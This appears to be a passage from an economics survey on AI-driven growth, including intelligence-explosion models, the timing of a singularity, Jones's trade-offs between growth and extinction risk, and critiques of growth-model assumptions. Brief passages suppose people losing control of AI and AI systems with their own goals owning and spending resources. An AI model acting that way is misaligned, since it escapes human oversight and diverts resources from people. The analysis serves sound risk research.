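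Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress while holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing can do on tasks that AI can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit research. Improving only capability also has a limit, because the same AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 people and there are 500 human researchers, research effort can't exceed that of 1,500 people, even if AI can do every task.

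An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return on research, which has to be above one:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The second formula is another form of the bottleneck rule above. The human share has to shrink quickly but never needs to reach zero, so an explosion doesn't require full automation.

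In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency grows by 0.92 and research staff by 0.86 a year (both as continuously compounded rates), so the efficiency return is 1.07. The capability return is much higher, at 3.45. It would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero, the case in which tasks cannot replace one another at all. Tadepalli also draws 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence:

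| Returns above one | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how wide the ranges are. More usefully, efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws. The pace of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

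The capability estimate may be too optimistic, however. It relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than this horizon and none that is longer. In the central case, each doubling of the horizon then automates 60% of the research work that people still do. But research can be hard for reasons other than length. Choosing a promising question may take an afternoon and still be beyond a system that can program for a week. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, and a system with one could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

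The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments. If AI companies have to test every idea on large numbers of chips, additional AI researchers will mostly wait for chips, and neither return measures that delay.

### When would it happen?

None of these conditions specifies when a singularity would occur, and Davidson and colleagues say that an economy only slightly above their threshold may take many decades to reach one.

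When only software improves, the date at which the growth model reaches infinity is very sensitive to βS. According to their column, the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Suppose that fully automated research starts at that pace, with a fixed number of chips and λ equal to one. Efficiency then becomes infinite in less than two years if βS is 0.5, in about nine years if it is 0.9, and in about ninety if it is 0.99. If βS is exactly one, efficiency triples every year forever. No one can measure βS precisely enough to distinguish between 0.9, 0.99 and one.

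*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as AI gets better. The threshold for an explosion stays the same, but its date becomes a range. In the paper's main illustration, each improvement doubles AI's capability. The first takes 4.5 months on average, and the average wait for each later one is 76% as long as for the one before. Capability becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but one run in twenty takes less than 10 months and one in twenty takes more than 32. Li and colleagues say that these numbers are not forecasts.

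Waiting doesn't improve the forecast much. At any point in the process, the remaining time has a 90% chance of being between about half and 1.7 times its average. Acceleration is also hard to detect. In the same illustration, an observer who knew the original pace exactly would need about eight doublings to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error either way. By then, almost 17 of the 19 months would have passed on average.

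Ord's main concern is how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Someone has to train the next model or build the next chip before an improvement can help with further research, but the usual equations assume that it helps immediately. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round brings only a finite gain, so growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains become. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research.

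Ord describes an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, this singularity disappears, but computers still become 16 times faster every year once doublings reach that limit.

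The distinction between infinite and very fast growth may therefore matter little to the people living through it. Ord thinks a plausible course is exponential growth at today's pace, then acceleration as machines take over research, then much faster exponential growth, and finally a slowdown as AI approaches some limit. People could easily mistake the acceleration for the start of a singularity. For example, a growth rate that rose by ten percentage points every month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, would look like the start of one but never produce one.

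Generation times also affect Davidson and his co-authors' six-year simulation. Ord estimates that an improvement to the software around an AI model can take seconds and a better way of training models takes months, while a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The total in the simulation is 1.33, of which hardware research contributes 0.25. If most of the results of that research took longer than six years to reach chip factories, the total for that period would be about 1.08. Growth would still accelerate, but the total would be so close to the threshold of one that the wait could be several times as long.

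## The case for putting catastrophe in the model

In these models, people always survive to benefit from research, however much it speeds up. Many AI researchers think human survival is far from certain. Jones describes two ways advanced AI could kill everyone. Someone could use it to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. Or people could lose control of the AI, a danger he compares to learning that an alien spaceship is near Pluto and heading for Earth.

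### Why output forecasts leave out extinction

Growth models assume that there are people to produce and consume output. Economists usually set the population in advance, so nothing that happens in the model can wipe it out. The equation for a fully automated economy, Y = B · K, leaves people out entirely, so in the model machines could keep building machines and output could keep rising after everyone had died.

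Few forecasts show the possibility of catastrophe. An exception is *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which charts future world GDP per person in four growth scenarios and in the event of human extinction.

Adding a 1% chance of extinction to a GDP forecast lowers expected output by only 1%, or about half a year's growth. But people put a much higher value on avoiding that risk. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so a 1% risk of death counts as a loss of $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

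Economists who want to include catastrophe therefore measure welfare instead of output:

expected welfare = (1 − δ) · U

Here U is the value of all future years of life, and δ is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Being dead has a value of zero. The formula requires a value for a year of life, which ordinary growth models don't need.

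### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this approach to ask when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the sum simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new level of consumption for ever. If people use the AI for T years, their expected welfare is proportional to

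e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the value, or utility, of a year lived at consumption c. Using the AI slightly longer raises utility at the rate g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c) altogether. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) < g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With growth at 10%, even the first year of AI is therefore worth the risk only if δ is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

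Jones tries two values for the yearly risk. At 2%, people shouldn't use the AI at all. At 1%, they should use it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1 (known as log utility), to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3.

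| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above one. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's numbers give u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, however much consumption grows. Log utility has no ceiling, so in a second version of the model that uses it, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer a γ above one for other reasons.

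Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With γ at 2, someone living on half the average American's consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone living on twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. But everyone faces the same risk of extinction, so no single choice suits both.

### Longer lives

In the second version, the risk comes only once, when people start to use the AI, and the growth follows over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, 1% of people die each year, and society discounts the future by a further 1% a year. With γ at 2, this future is worth 325 units of welfare. Growth of 10% would raise that to 342, and infinite consumption to 350. The largest acceptable risk is the one that cancels the gain, which is 4.9% (1 − 325/342) for 10% growth and 7.1% (1 − 325/350) for infinite consumption.

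Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| What AI brings if people survive it | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 26.9% |

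The longer lives matter more than the growth, because a second car is worth less than the first, but an extra decade of life doesn't lose value in the same way. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of catastrophe of about 26%, even if growth stayed at 2%.

The table compares using AI at once with never using it, so it doesn't show that people should accept a risk of 26%. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. With his numbers and γ at 2, waiting ten years for an AI that brings fast growth and halves the death rate is only just worthwhile if the delay cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. In its corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

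The table also assumes that AI is certain to deliver its benefits if it doesn't kill everyone. If there were only an even chance of 10% growth, and otherwise nothing changed, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a range of scenarios for growth and existential risk. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Jones describes the paper as a rich framework for weighing AI's benefits against that risk.

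Caring more about the distant future makes people more cautious if AI brings only consumption. With much less discounting, the risk they would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That result depends heavily on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

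All these calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones points out that many people would consider extinction worse, which would make them more cautious than the table implies.

### Would slower growth be safer?

Jones's model assumes that an economy without advanced AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are dangerous even if nobody invents anything else. Suppose current technology brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 5% if the world takes 50 years to move on to something safer, and about 2.5% if it takes 25. If technology stops improving, the yearly risk never ends and catastrophe is eventually certain.

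Faster progress helps in this example only because conditions later become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries, even if new technology always adds to the danger. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above one.

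They illustrate this with a simulation in which the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so even where faster growth reduces risk, the reduction may be small.

AI may instead be dangerous mainly while people are introducing it. If each new system brings a fixed risk, introducing the systems sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never introducing them avoids it. If haste makes each system more dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time for testing, faster progress raises the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk, in a passage from the December 2025 version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They add in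 their abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

The safest pace of technological progress depends on the balance between the risk from existing technology and the risk from introducing new technology. Nobody has measured either risk, but suppose that, at today's pace, existing technology brings a total risk of catastrophe of 10% and introducing new technology brings 2.5%. If doubling the pace halves the first risk and doubles the second, the safest pace is twice today's, with a total risk of about 10% instead of 12.5%. If the two starting figures were swapped, the safest pace would be half of today's.

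The argument for speed also applies only if all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but protective measures don't improve any faster. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Faster progress in AI alone could have this effect if governments and safety researchers couldn't keep up.

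Their richer society becomes safer because a single planner weighs consumption against risk for everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, one commenter objects that governments may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich their citizens are. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, describes a similar problem among AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but sees little point in slowing down alone. In a market equilibrium, a company that races ahead gets much of the profit and bears only a tiny part of the risk to humanity. Equilibrium models can include this problem, but only if economists explicitly model the risk.

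### How much is safety worth?

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mainly by working less and going out less. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

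Jones models a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even if they care nothing about future generations. When he varies the inputs at random, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of cases it is zero because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

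These figures seem far too high given the model's inputs. Jones values an average American's remaining life ten years from now at about 120 times annual consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.6 years of GDP, or 6% a year for ten years. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which removes only a third of the risk. The equations, at least in the March 2025 version, appear to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

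With the full cost included, the first dollar spent on safety yields about 42 cents of benefit, so a selfish person would spend nothing. Less cautious assumptions do justify spending. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in one variation, justifies spending 2% to 3% of GDP a year. A 5% risk of extinction justifies about 8%, even for selfish people.

Jones's more modest proposal doesn't depend on the model. In his 2026 slides he suggests that the United States spend $100 billion a year on AI safety, about a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years, that would be worthwhile for Americans if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.96%. He guesses that AI companies and others now spend perhaps $1 billion a year. He suggests a heavy tax on AI chips to raise the money and slow the race between companies.

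### When one link breaks

Jones argued in 2026 that the same weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring its harms sooner. Growth takes off only after machines can do nearly every essential task, but an attacker needs to disrupt only one. An AI system that was better than any person at software engineering but at nothing else could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

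The elasticity of substitution σ determines how lopsided gains and losses are. The table shows the effect of changing one task that accounts for 5% of spending while every other task stays the same.

| σ | Output if the task becomes ten times more plentiful | Output if 90% of the task is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +2% | −65% |
| 0.5 | +5% | −31% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | +12% | −11% |
| 2 | +23% | −7% |

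At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, losing most of this small task would cost the economy about 30 times as much as a tenfold increase would gain. Jones's examples include the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* and the broken supply chains of the pandemic. He also mentions the machines that print advanced computer chips, which come from a single Dutch company, ASML.

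These are losses before anyone responds. Firms would move workers to the damaged task and look for substitutes, so the damage would shrink over months or years. Attackers have weak links too, since a design for a virus is useless to someone who can't make it in a laboratory. AI could also help defenders find flaws in software before attackers do. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that need only a computer, and for damage that spreads before anyone can repair it, as a pandemic would.

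### Losses short of extinction

AI could also do great harm without threatening humanity's survival, for example by causing a financial crisis. If firms borrow heavily to build data centres and weak links delay the profits, they may be unable to repay their debts, even if AI eventually earns far more than it cost. Models in which every market clears and investors know the future have no such crises. A crisis that cost 5% of GDP for five years would take away a quarter of a year's income. By the usual value of a life, that is about as bad as a 0.14% risk of death, so a severe crisis matters much less than even a small chance of extinction.

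Demand could also collapse if AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, who save more of it. Suppose workers spend 95% of their income on consumption and owners spend 50%. If workers' share of income falls from 60% to 30%, consumption falls from 77% of output to about 64%, and investment has to rise from 23% to about 36% to make up the difference. In a standard growth model, interest rates fall until firms want to invest that much. In reality, firms that are losing customers may not want to expand, and would cut jobs instead.

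O'Neill and colleagues argue that mass unemployment would require policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income, partly to sustain demand. The danger is smaller if AI makes new machines very profitable, since firms would then have good reason to invest. It is greatest if AI replaces many workers without raising productivity much.

A society can also fight over who gets its output even as that output grows. Jones says that an economy in which AI replaced most jobs would be rich enough to make everyone better off, so he treats the division of income as a political problem. Growth models mostly leave that problem out by assuming that owners keep what they earn and that nobody spends resources on seizing or defending it. O'Neill and colleagues worry that AI will concentrate power and that misinformation will weaken the institutions that would have to manage the conflict.

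Jones's own utility function shows how much the distribution of consumption matters. With γ at 2, cutting someone's consumption in half lowers the value of a year of their life from 6 to 5, while infinite consumption raises it only from 6 to 7. If half the population had infinite consumption and the other half consumed half as much as now, GDP would be infinite but average welfare would be the same as today.

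### Do the probabilities mean anything?

The main objection to these models is that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause extinction. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He also cites Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting an event that has never happened. Interest rates might reflect what investors expect, but nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction.

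One reply is that leaving extinction out of a model amounts to setting its probability at zero, and the evidence for zero is no better than the evidence for 5%.

Jones also replies by calculating the largest acceptable risk instead of assuming what the risk is. This separates what people want from what they believe, but someone still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below the limit. With γ at 2 and fast growth alone, the limit is 4.9%, so the median researcher's estimate would be a reason not to proceed. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, and the same estimate would be low enough to proceed. The decision then depends on how much AI would lower the death rate, which is as uncertain as the risk of extinction.

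The case for spending on safety needs less precision. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future. The case also doesn't rely on the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that extreme risks can make expected losses infinite, since Jones's models put a finite value on the future. The case for spending $100 billion a year depends on whether the money could lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points. That is also hard to know, but a government can judge it without deciding whether the total risk is 1% or 10%.

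The decision whether to build the technology at all is much more sensitive to the estimated risk. With log utility, the optimal choice in Jones's first model is 40 years of AI use if the yearly risk is 1% and none if it is 2%. No survey of experts is precise enough to distinguish between those two figures.

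## Do standard models rule out extreme outcomes by assumption?

Some people who work on AI safety think economists predict modest effects from AI because their models leave out the most important possibilities. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that economics students learn to divide inputs into labour and capital, so they classify artificial general intelligence (AGI) as capital, like injection-moulding machines, and never ask what a new kind of worker would do. By AGI he means chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He also thinks economists' training leads them to expect markets to settle into equilibrium, to treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing, and to forget that taking people's property by force can be more profitable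 than trading with them.

A 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, makes a related criticism. It argues that the hard part of modelling is deciding which few numbers should represent the world, and that the mathematics afterwards is comparatively easy. Suppose a model leaves out ten questions, each of which could reverse its conclusion, and the usual answer to each has a 60% chance of being right. The conclusion then has only a 0.6% chance of holding. But this calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that a single wrong answer ruins the result. If each answer had a 95% chance of being right, the conclusion would have a 60% chance of holding. Models of explosive growth also depend on many assumptions, so the same arithmetic applies to them too.

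### Can a market for AGI settle?

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes argues that supply and demand for AGI would keep raising each other, with growth far above 100% a year, until solar cells and factories covered the Earth. He reasons that when a country's population grows, the extra people find useful things to do, so wages don't stay low. When demand for a manufactured product grows, firms build factories and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price doesn't stay high. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. If its price were high, firms would rush to make more of it, and if its price were low, it would be profitable to find new uses for it.

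In the comments he explains what he means by settling. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until manufacturers built more factories, and then the price would return to normal. His argument is about equilibrium as a point of rest and doesn't rule out market equilibrium.

Byrnes's two principles lead to a familiar model. If extra AGI always finds equally valuable work, output rises in proportion to the number of machines, as in Y = B · K. If AGI also gets cheaper as the economy makes more of it, B rises with the size of the economy, and growth is hyperbolic. Every market can clear throughout. Equilibrium models can therefore represent what Byrnes describes, and his complaint is about economists who never consider those models.

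### Five assumptions and what they exclude

The disputed assumptions are easier to judge separately.

| Assumption | Outcome it excludes | Models that make it | Models that drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do only a fixed list of tasks | Automation that keeps spreading | Acemoglu; Arnon | Jones and Tonetti; *GATE* |
| Technology improves at a given rate | Discovery that speeds itself up | Solow | Davidson and colleagues; Jones and Tonetti |
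| Nobody can build labour | Output that rises in step with machines | Solow | Erdil and Besiroglu; Restrepo |
| People always do some essential tasks | A singularity | One of Jones and Tonetti's cases | Another of their cases; Restrepo |
| Humanity survives | Extinction | Nearly all growth models | Jones's work on AI risk; Trammell and Aschenbrenner |

Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case drops the first four assumptions at once, with competitive markets throughout.

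A fixed list of tasks limits the estimated productivity gain however good AI becomes. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts newer numbers into Acemoglu's formula. It extrapolates from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to a productivity gain of 175% over ten years. Keeping his figures of 19.9% for exposed tasks and 57% for labour's share of their cost, it gets a total gain of about 20%. That is too high because the formula uses cost savings, and a firm can't save 175% of a cost. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done saves 64% of the labour cost, which brings the total down to about 7%. Even if labour in these tasks cost nothing, the formula would give only 11%. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's adjustment for tasks that firms wouldn't find profitable to automate.

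In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, for example by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. Wages then depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, but if they don't, wages may rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. The modeller's choice between these two assumptions therefore determines much of the result.

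Trammell doubts that lists of tasks are a natural way to describe work. In an interview with Epoch AI, he pointed out that the first model of this kind appeared in 1998, a year after the US government released its database of occupational tasks. He gave an example from Pamela Mishkin, a co-author of *GPTs are GPTs*, who has to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. A language model might write the email faster, but she would then have to learn its wording before the call, so it's quicker to write it herself. Counting the email as automatable would therefore predict a gain that doesn't occur. If AI later becomes able to do both tasks, the whole gain comes at once. It may also be larger than predicted, because a system that remembers every email and call could use what it learns from each task in all the others.

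Critics of Acemoglu object most to the assumption that technology improves at a given rate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while dismissing its effect on research in one sentence. It argues that a mild change, such as more fields relying on heavy computing, could double productivity growth without a singularity.

Some assumptions in models that include research instead make extreme outcomes too easy. In the usual ideas production function, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because there is a limit to how much any number of engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes. He adds that large AI systems might raise the limit by coordinating better than groups of people do. These models also tend to ignore firms' incentives to pay for research. If rivals overtake every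 new product within weeks, firms can't earn back the cost of inventing it, and investment may fall even though discovery has become easy.

Byrnes's complaint about capital also concerns whether labour can be built. A Cobb–Douglas function gives very different results depending on whether AI is counted as capital or labour. Suppose an economy acquires AI systems that cost as much as all its existing capital and can do the work of ten times its workforce. Counting them as capital raises output by 26%, while counting them as labour makes output about five times as large. A task-based model avoids this mistake because it lets machines replace people within each task, however the machines are classified. Byrnes is therefore right about the common shortcut of counting AI as capital, but wrong if he means that economists have no alternative.

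Relying on comparative advantage can lead to the same mistake. This is the principle that people gain from specialising even if someone else is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. If the hospital could run another copy of the surgeon for a few cents an hour, the secretary's work would be worth only a few cents an hour. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that the principle would still hold if human wages were one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. In Restrepo's model, too, the cost of computing power limits wages.

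Assuming that some tasks will always be done by humans rules out a singularity only if growth depends on those tasks, and it doesn't depend on the work Restrepo calls supplementary. Over ten years, the assumption makes little difference either way.

Economists drop the assumption of survival less often than any other, but some do drop it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the firms using it don't bear all of them. Acemoglu is the economist best known for small estimates of AI's productivity effects, but he has also studied large dangers, using a different model built for a different question.

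### AI that owns, buys and takes

Even the models that include extinction treat it like an asteroid strike, as an event whose probability the economist chooses, and none of them includes an AI system with goals. The critics' charge is strongest on this point.

Economists who assume secure property rights also make an assumption about who holds power, because a property right is often just a database entry that a government is willing and able to enforce. Models also treat people as the only consumers and take their preferences as given. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can change what she wants by pointing something out or taking her somewhere new. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on their own aims, it wouldn't be obvious whether statisticians should count that spending as consumption.

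A reader of the essay asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail for these reasons, and doubted that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share would be among them. The essay's author named papers by Acemoglu and Trammell but did not want to focus on individual works. The reader has a good case about output, because in Y = B · K machines produce the same amount whoever owns them. Conclusions about welfare are much less secure, because they assume that people benefit from what the economy consumes. An economy in which AI systems spent 90% of output on their own projects could grow spectacularly while its human population was poor.

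The essay also complains that few economists study such questions. An economist who replied to it blamed academic publishing, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk. If so, economists probably publish more small changes to familiar models than their private views would justify.

### The economists' defence

Acemoglu told his critics, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, that he tried to be open about what he included and what he left out, and that it's "completely fine" for people to disagree with either. His estimate covers ten years and isn't a forecast of what AGI would do. It could be accurate even if the world were heading for a singularity, because Jones and Tonetti's three futures look almost the same for decades. Byrnes accepts that an economist may assume no great advance in AI for ten years, but says that such an important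 assumption belongs at the start of the paper.

A second defence is that models need measurable inputs. Experiments can show how much faster customer service workers become with AI. Nobody can run an experiment on AGI, so models that include it have to rely on guesses. *GATE*, for example, assumes that some amount of computing power is enough to automate everything, and then estimates what smaller amounts could automate. Trammell called that second step "totally made up", and his interviewer, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, largely agreed. Both hope for better data as AI takes over whole categories of work. Until then, the models that allow extreme outcomes have the weakest evidence for their most important numbers. But leaving out an effect because nobody can measure it is also a guess, because it sets the effect at zero.

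Economists also have a historical reason to be cautious about predicting extreme growth. Rinehart quotes Clancy's figure that GDP per person grew by roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century. In the United States, that century brought electric motors, cars, antibiotics and computers, but none of them permanently lifted growth to 10%. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* concedes that assuming no fundamental change mostly worked for earlier technologies.

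This record is good evidence about AI that can do half of all tasks, but not about AI that can do all of them. Each earlier machine took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, so the supply of workers still depended on births and migration, and no earlier technology had the property that makes growth explode in the models.

Trammell takes a more modest view of theory, calling it "primarily a destructive project", useful mainly for showing that something people thought inevitable isn't. On that view, a model with a singularity refutes the claim that growth must stay near 2%, and one with weak links shows that AGI need not cause an explosion, but neither model is enough to determine which outcome to expect.

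### Rare disasters and expected welfare

A forecast of the most likely outcome can be a bad basis for decisions even if it is correct. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, makes an extreme version of this argument. He argues that the historical record is too short to rule out very large damage from warming, so the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its severity increases (a fat-tailed distribution). An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future therefore depends on whether the probability of disaster falls faster than the value of a dollar rises.

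The invented numbers below use γ = 2, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Slowly falling chance | Chance × value | Quickly falling chance | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| One thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

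If the probability of a disaster falls slowly as disasters get worse, each worse disaster adds more to the total than the one before, so the total has no limit. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst cases. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. If the probability falls quickly instead, the total stays close to 1.1 and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

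Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The chance of a disaster has to fall slowly enough as disasters get worse, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If people can lose only a finite amount, the expected loss is finite. A practical objection is that a rule justifying unlimited spending against climate change would also justify it against asteroids and pandemics, with no way to divide the money among them.

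Human extinction is easier to analyze than Weitzman's case of infinite expected losses, because Jones's models assign extinction a finite loss. Weitzman (2011) said he cared more about the basic ideas than about the technical details his critics had attacked. The basic idea, that rare extremes can matter more than likely outcomes, doesn't require infinite losses.

Suppose an economist gives a 1% chance to a model in which income becomes infinite in 2060, and 99% to models with ordinary growth. The average forecast for 2060 income is then infinite, and it would still be infinite if the 1% were 0.001%. Averaging the forecasts of growth models is therefore useless unless someone first decides where the explosive models stop being valid.

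### The typical outcome and the average one

The difference between a typical and an average outcome is large even without infinities. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is an 80% chance that output grows by 2% a year for ten years, a 15% chance of 5% growth, a 4% chance of 15% growth, and a 1% chance that everyone dies and output falls to zero. The last two columns of the table show how much each unusual outcome changes the average, compared with growing by 2% for certain. The value of a year of life is in years of today's consumption, using Jones's numbers with γ = 2 and assuming that consumption rises with output.

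| Outcome | Chance | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Effect on mean output | Effect on the expected value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 80% | 1.22 | – | – |
| 5% growth | 15% | 1.63 | +0.061 | +0.031 |
| 15% growth | 4% | 4.05 | +0.113 | +0.023 |
| Extinction | 1% | 0 | −0.012 | −0.062 |

Median output rises by 22%, and mean output by 38%. A forecast of 22% would have an 80% chance of being exactly right, but it would miss two fifths of the expected gain. Most of the gap between the median and the mean comes from an outcome with a 4% chance. If that chance were 8%, with the added probability taken from the 2% growth outcome, the mean would rise to 49% and the median wouldn't change. The mean is the better guide for deciding how many power stations to build, but it depends most on the probability of this extreme outcome, which economists know least about.

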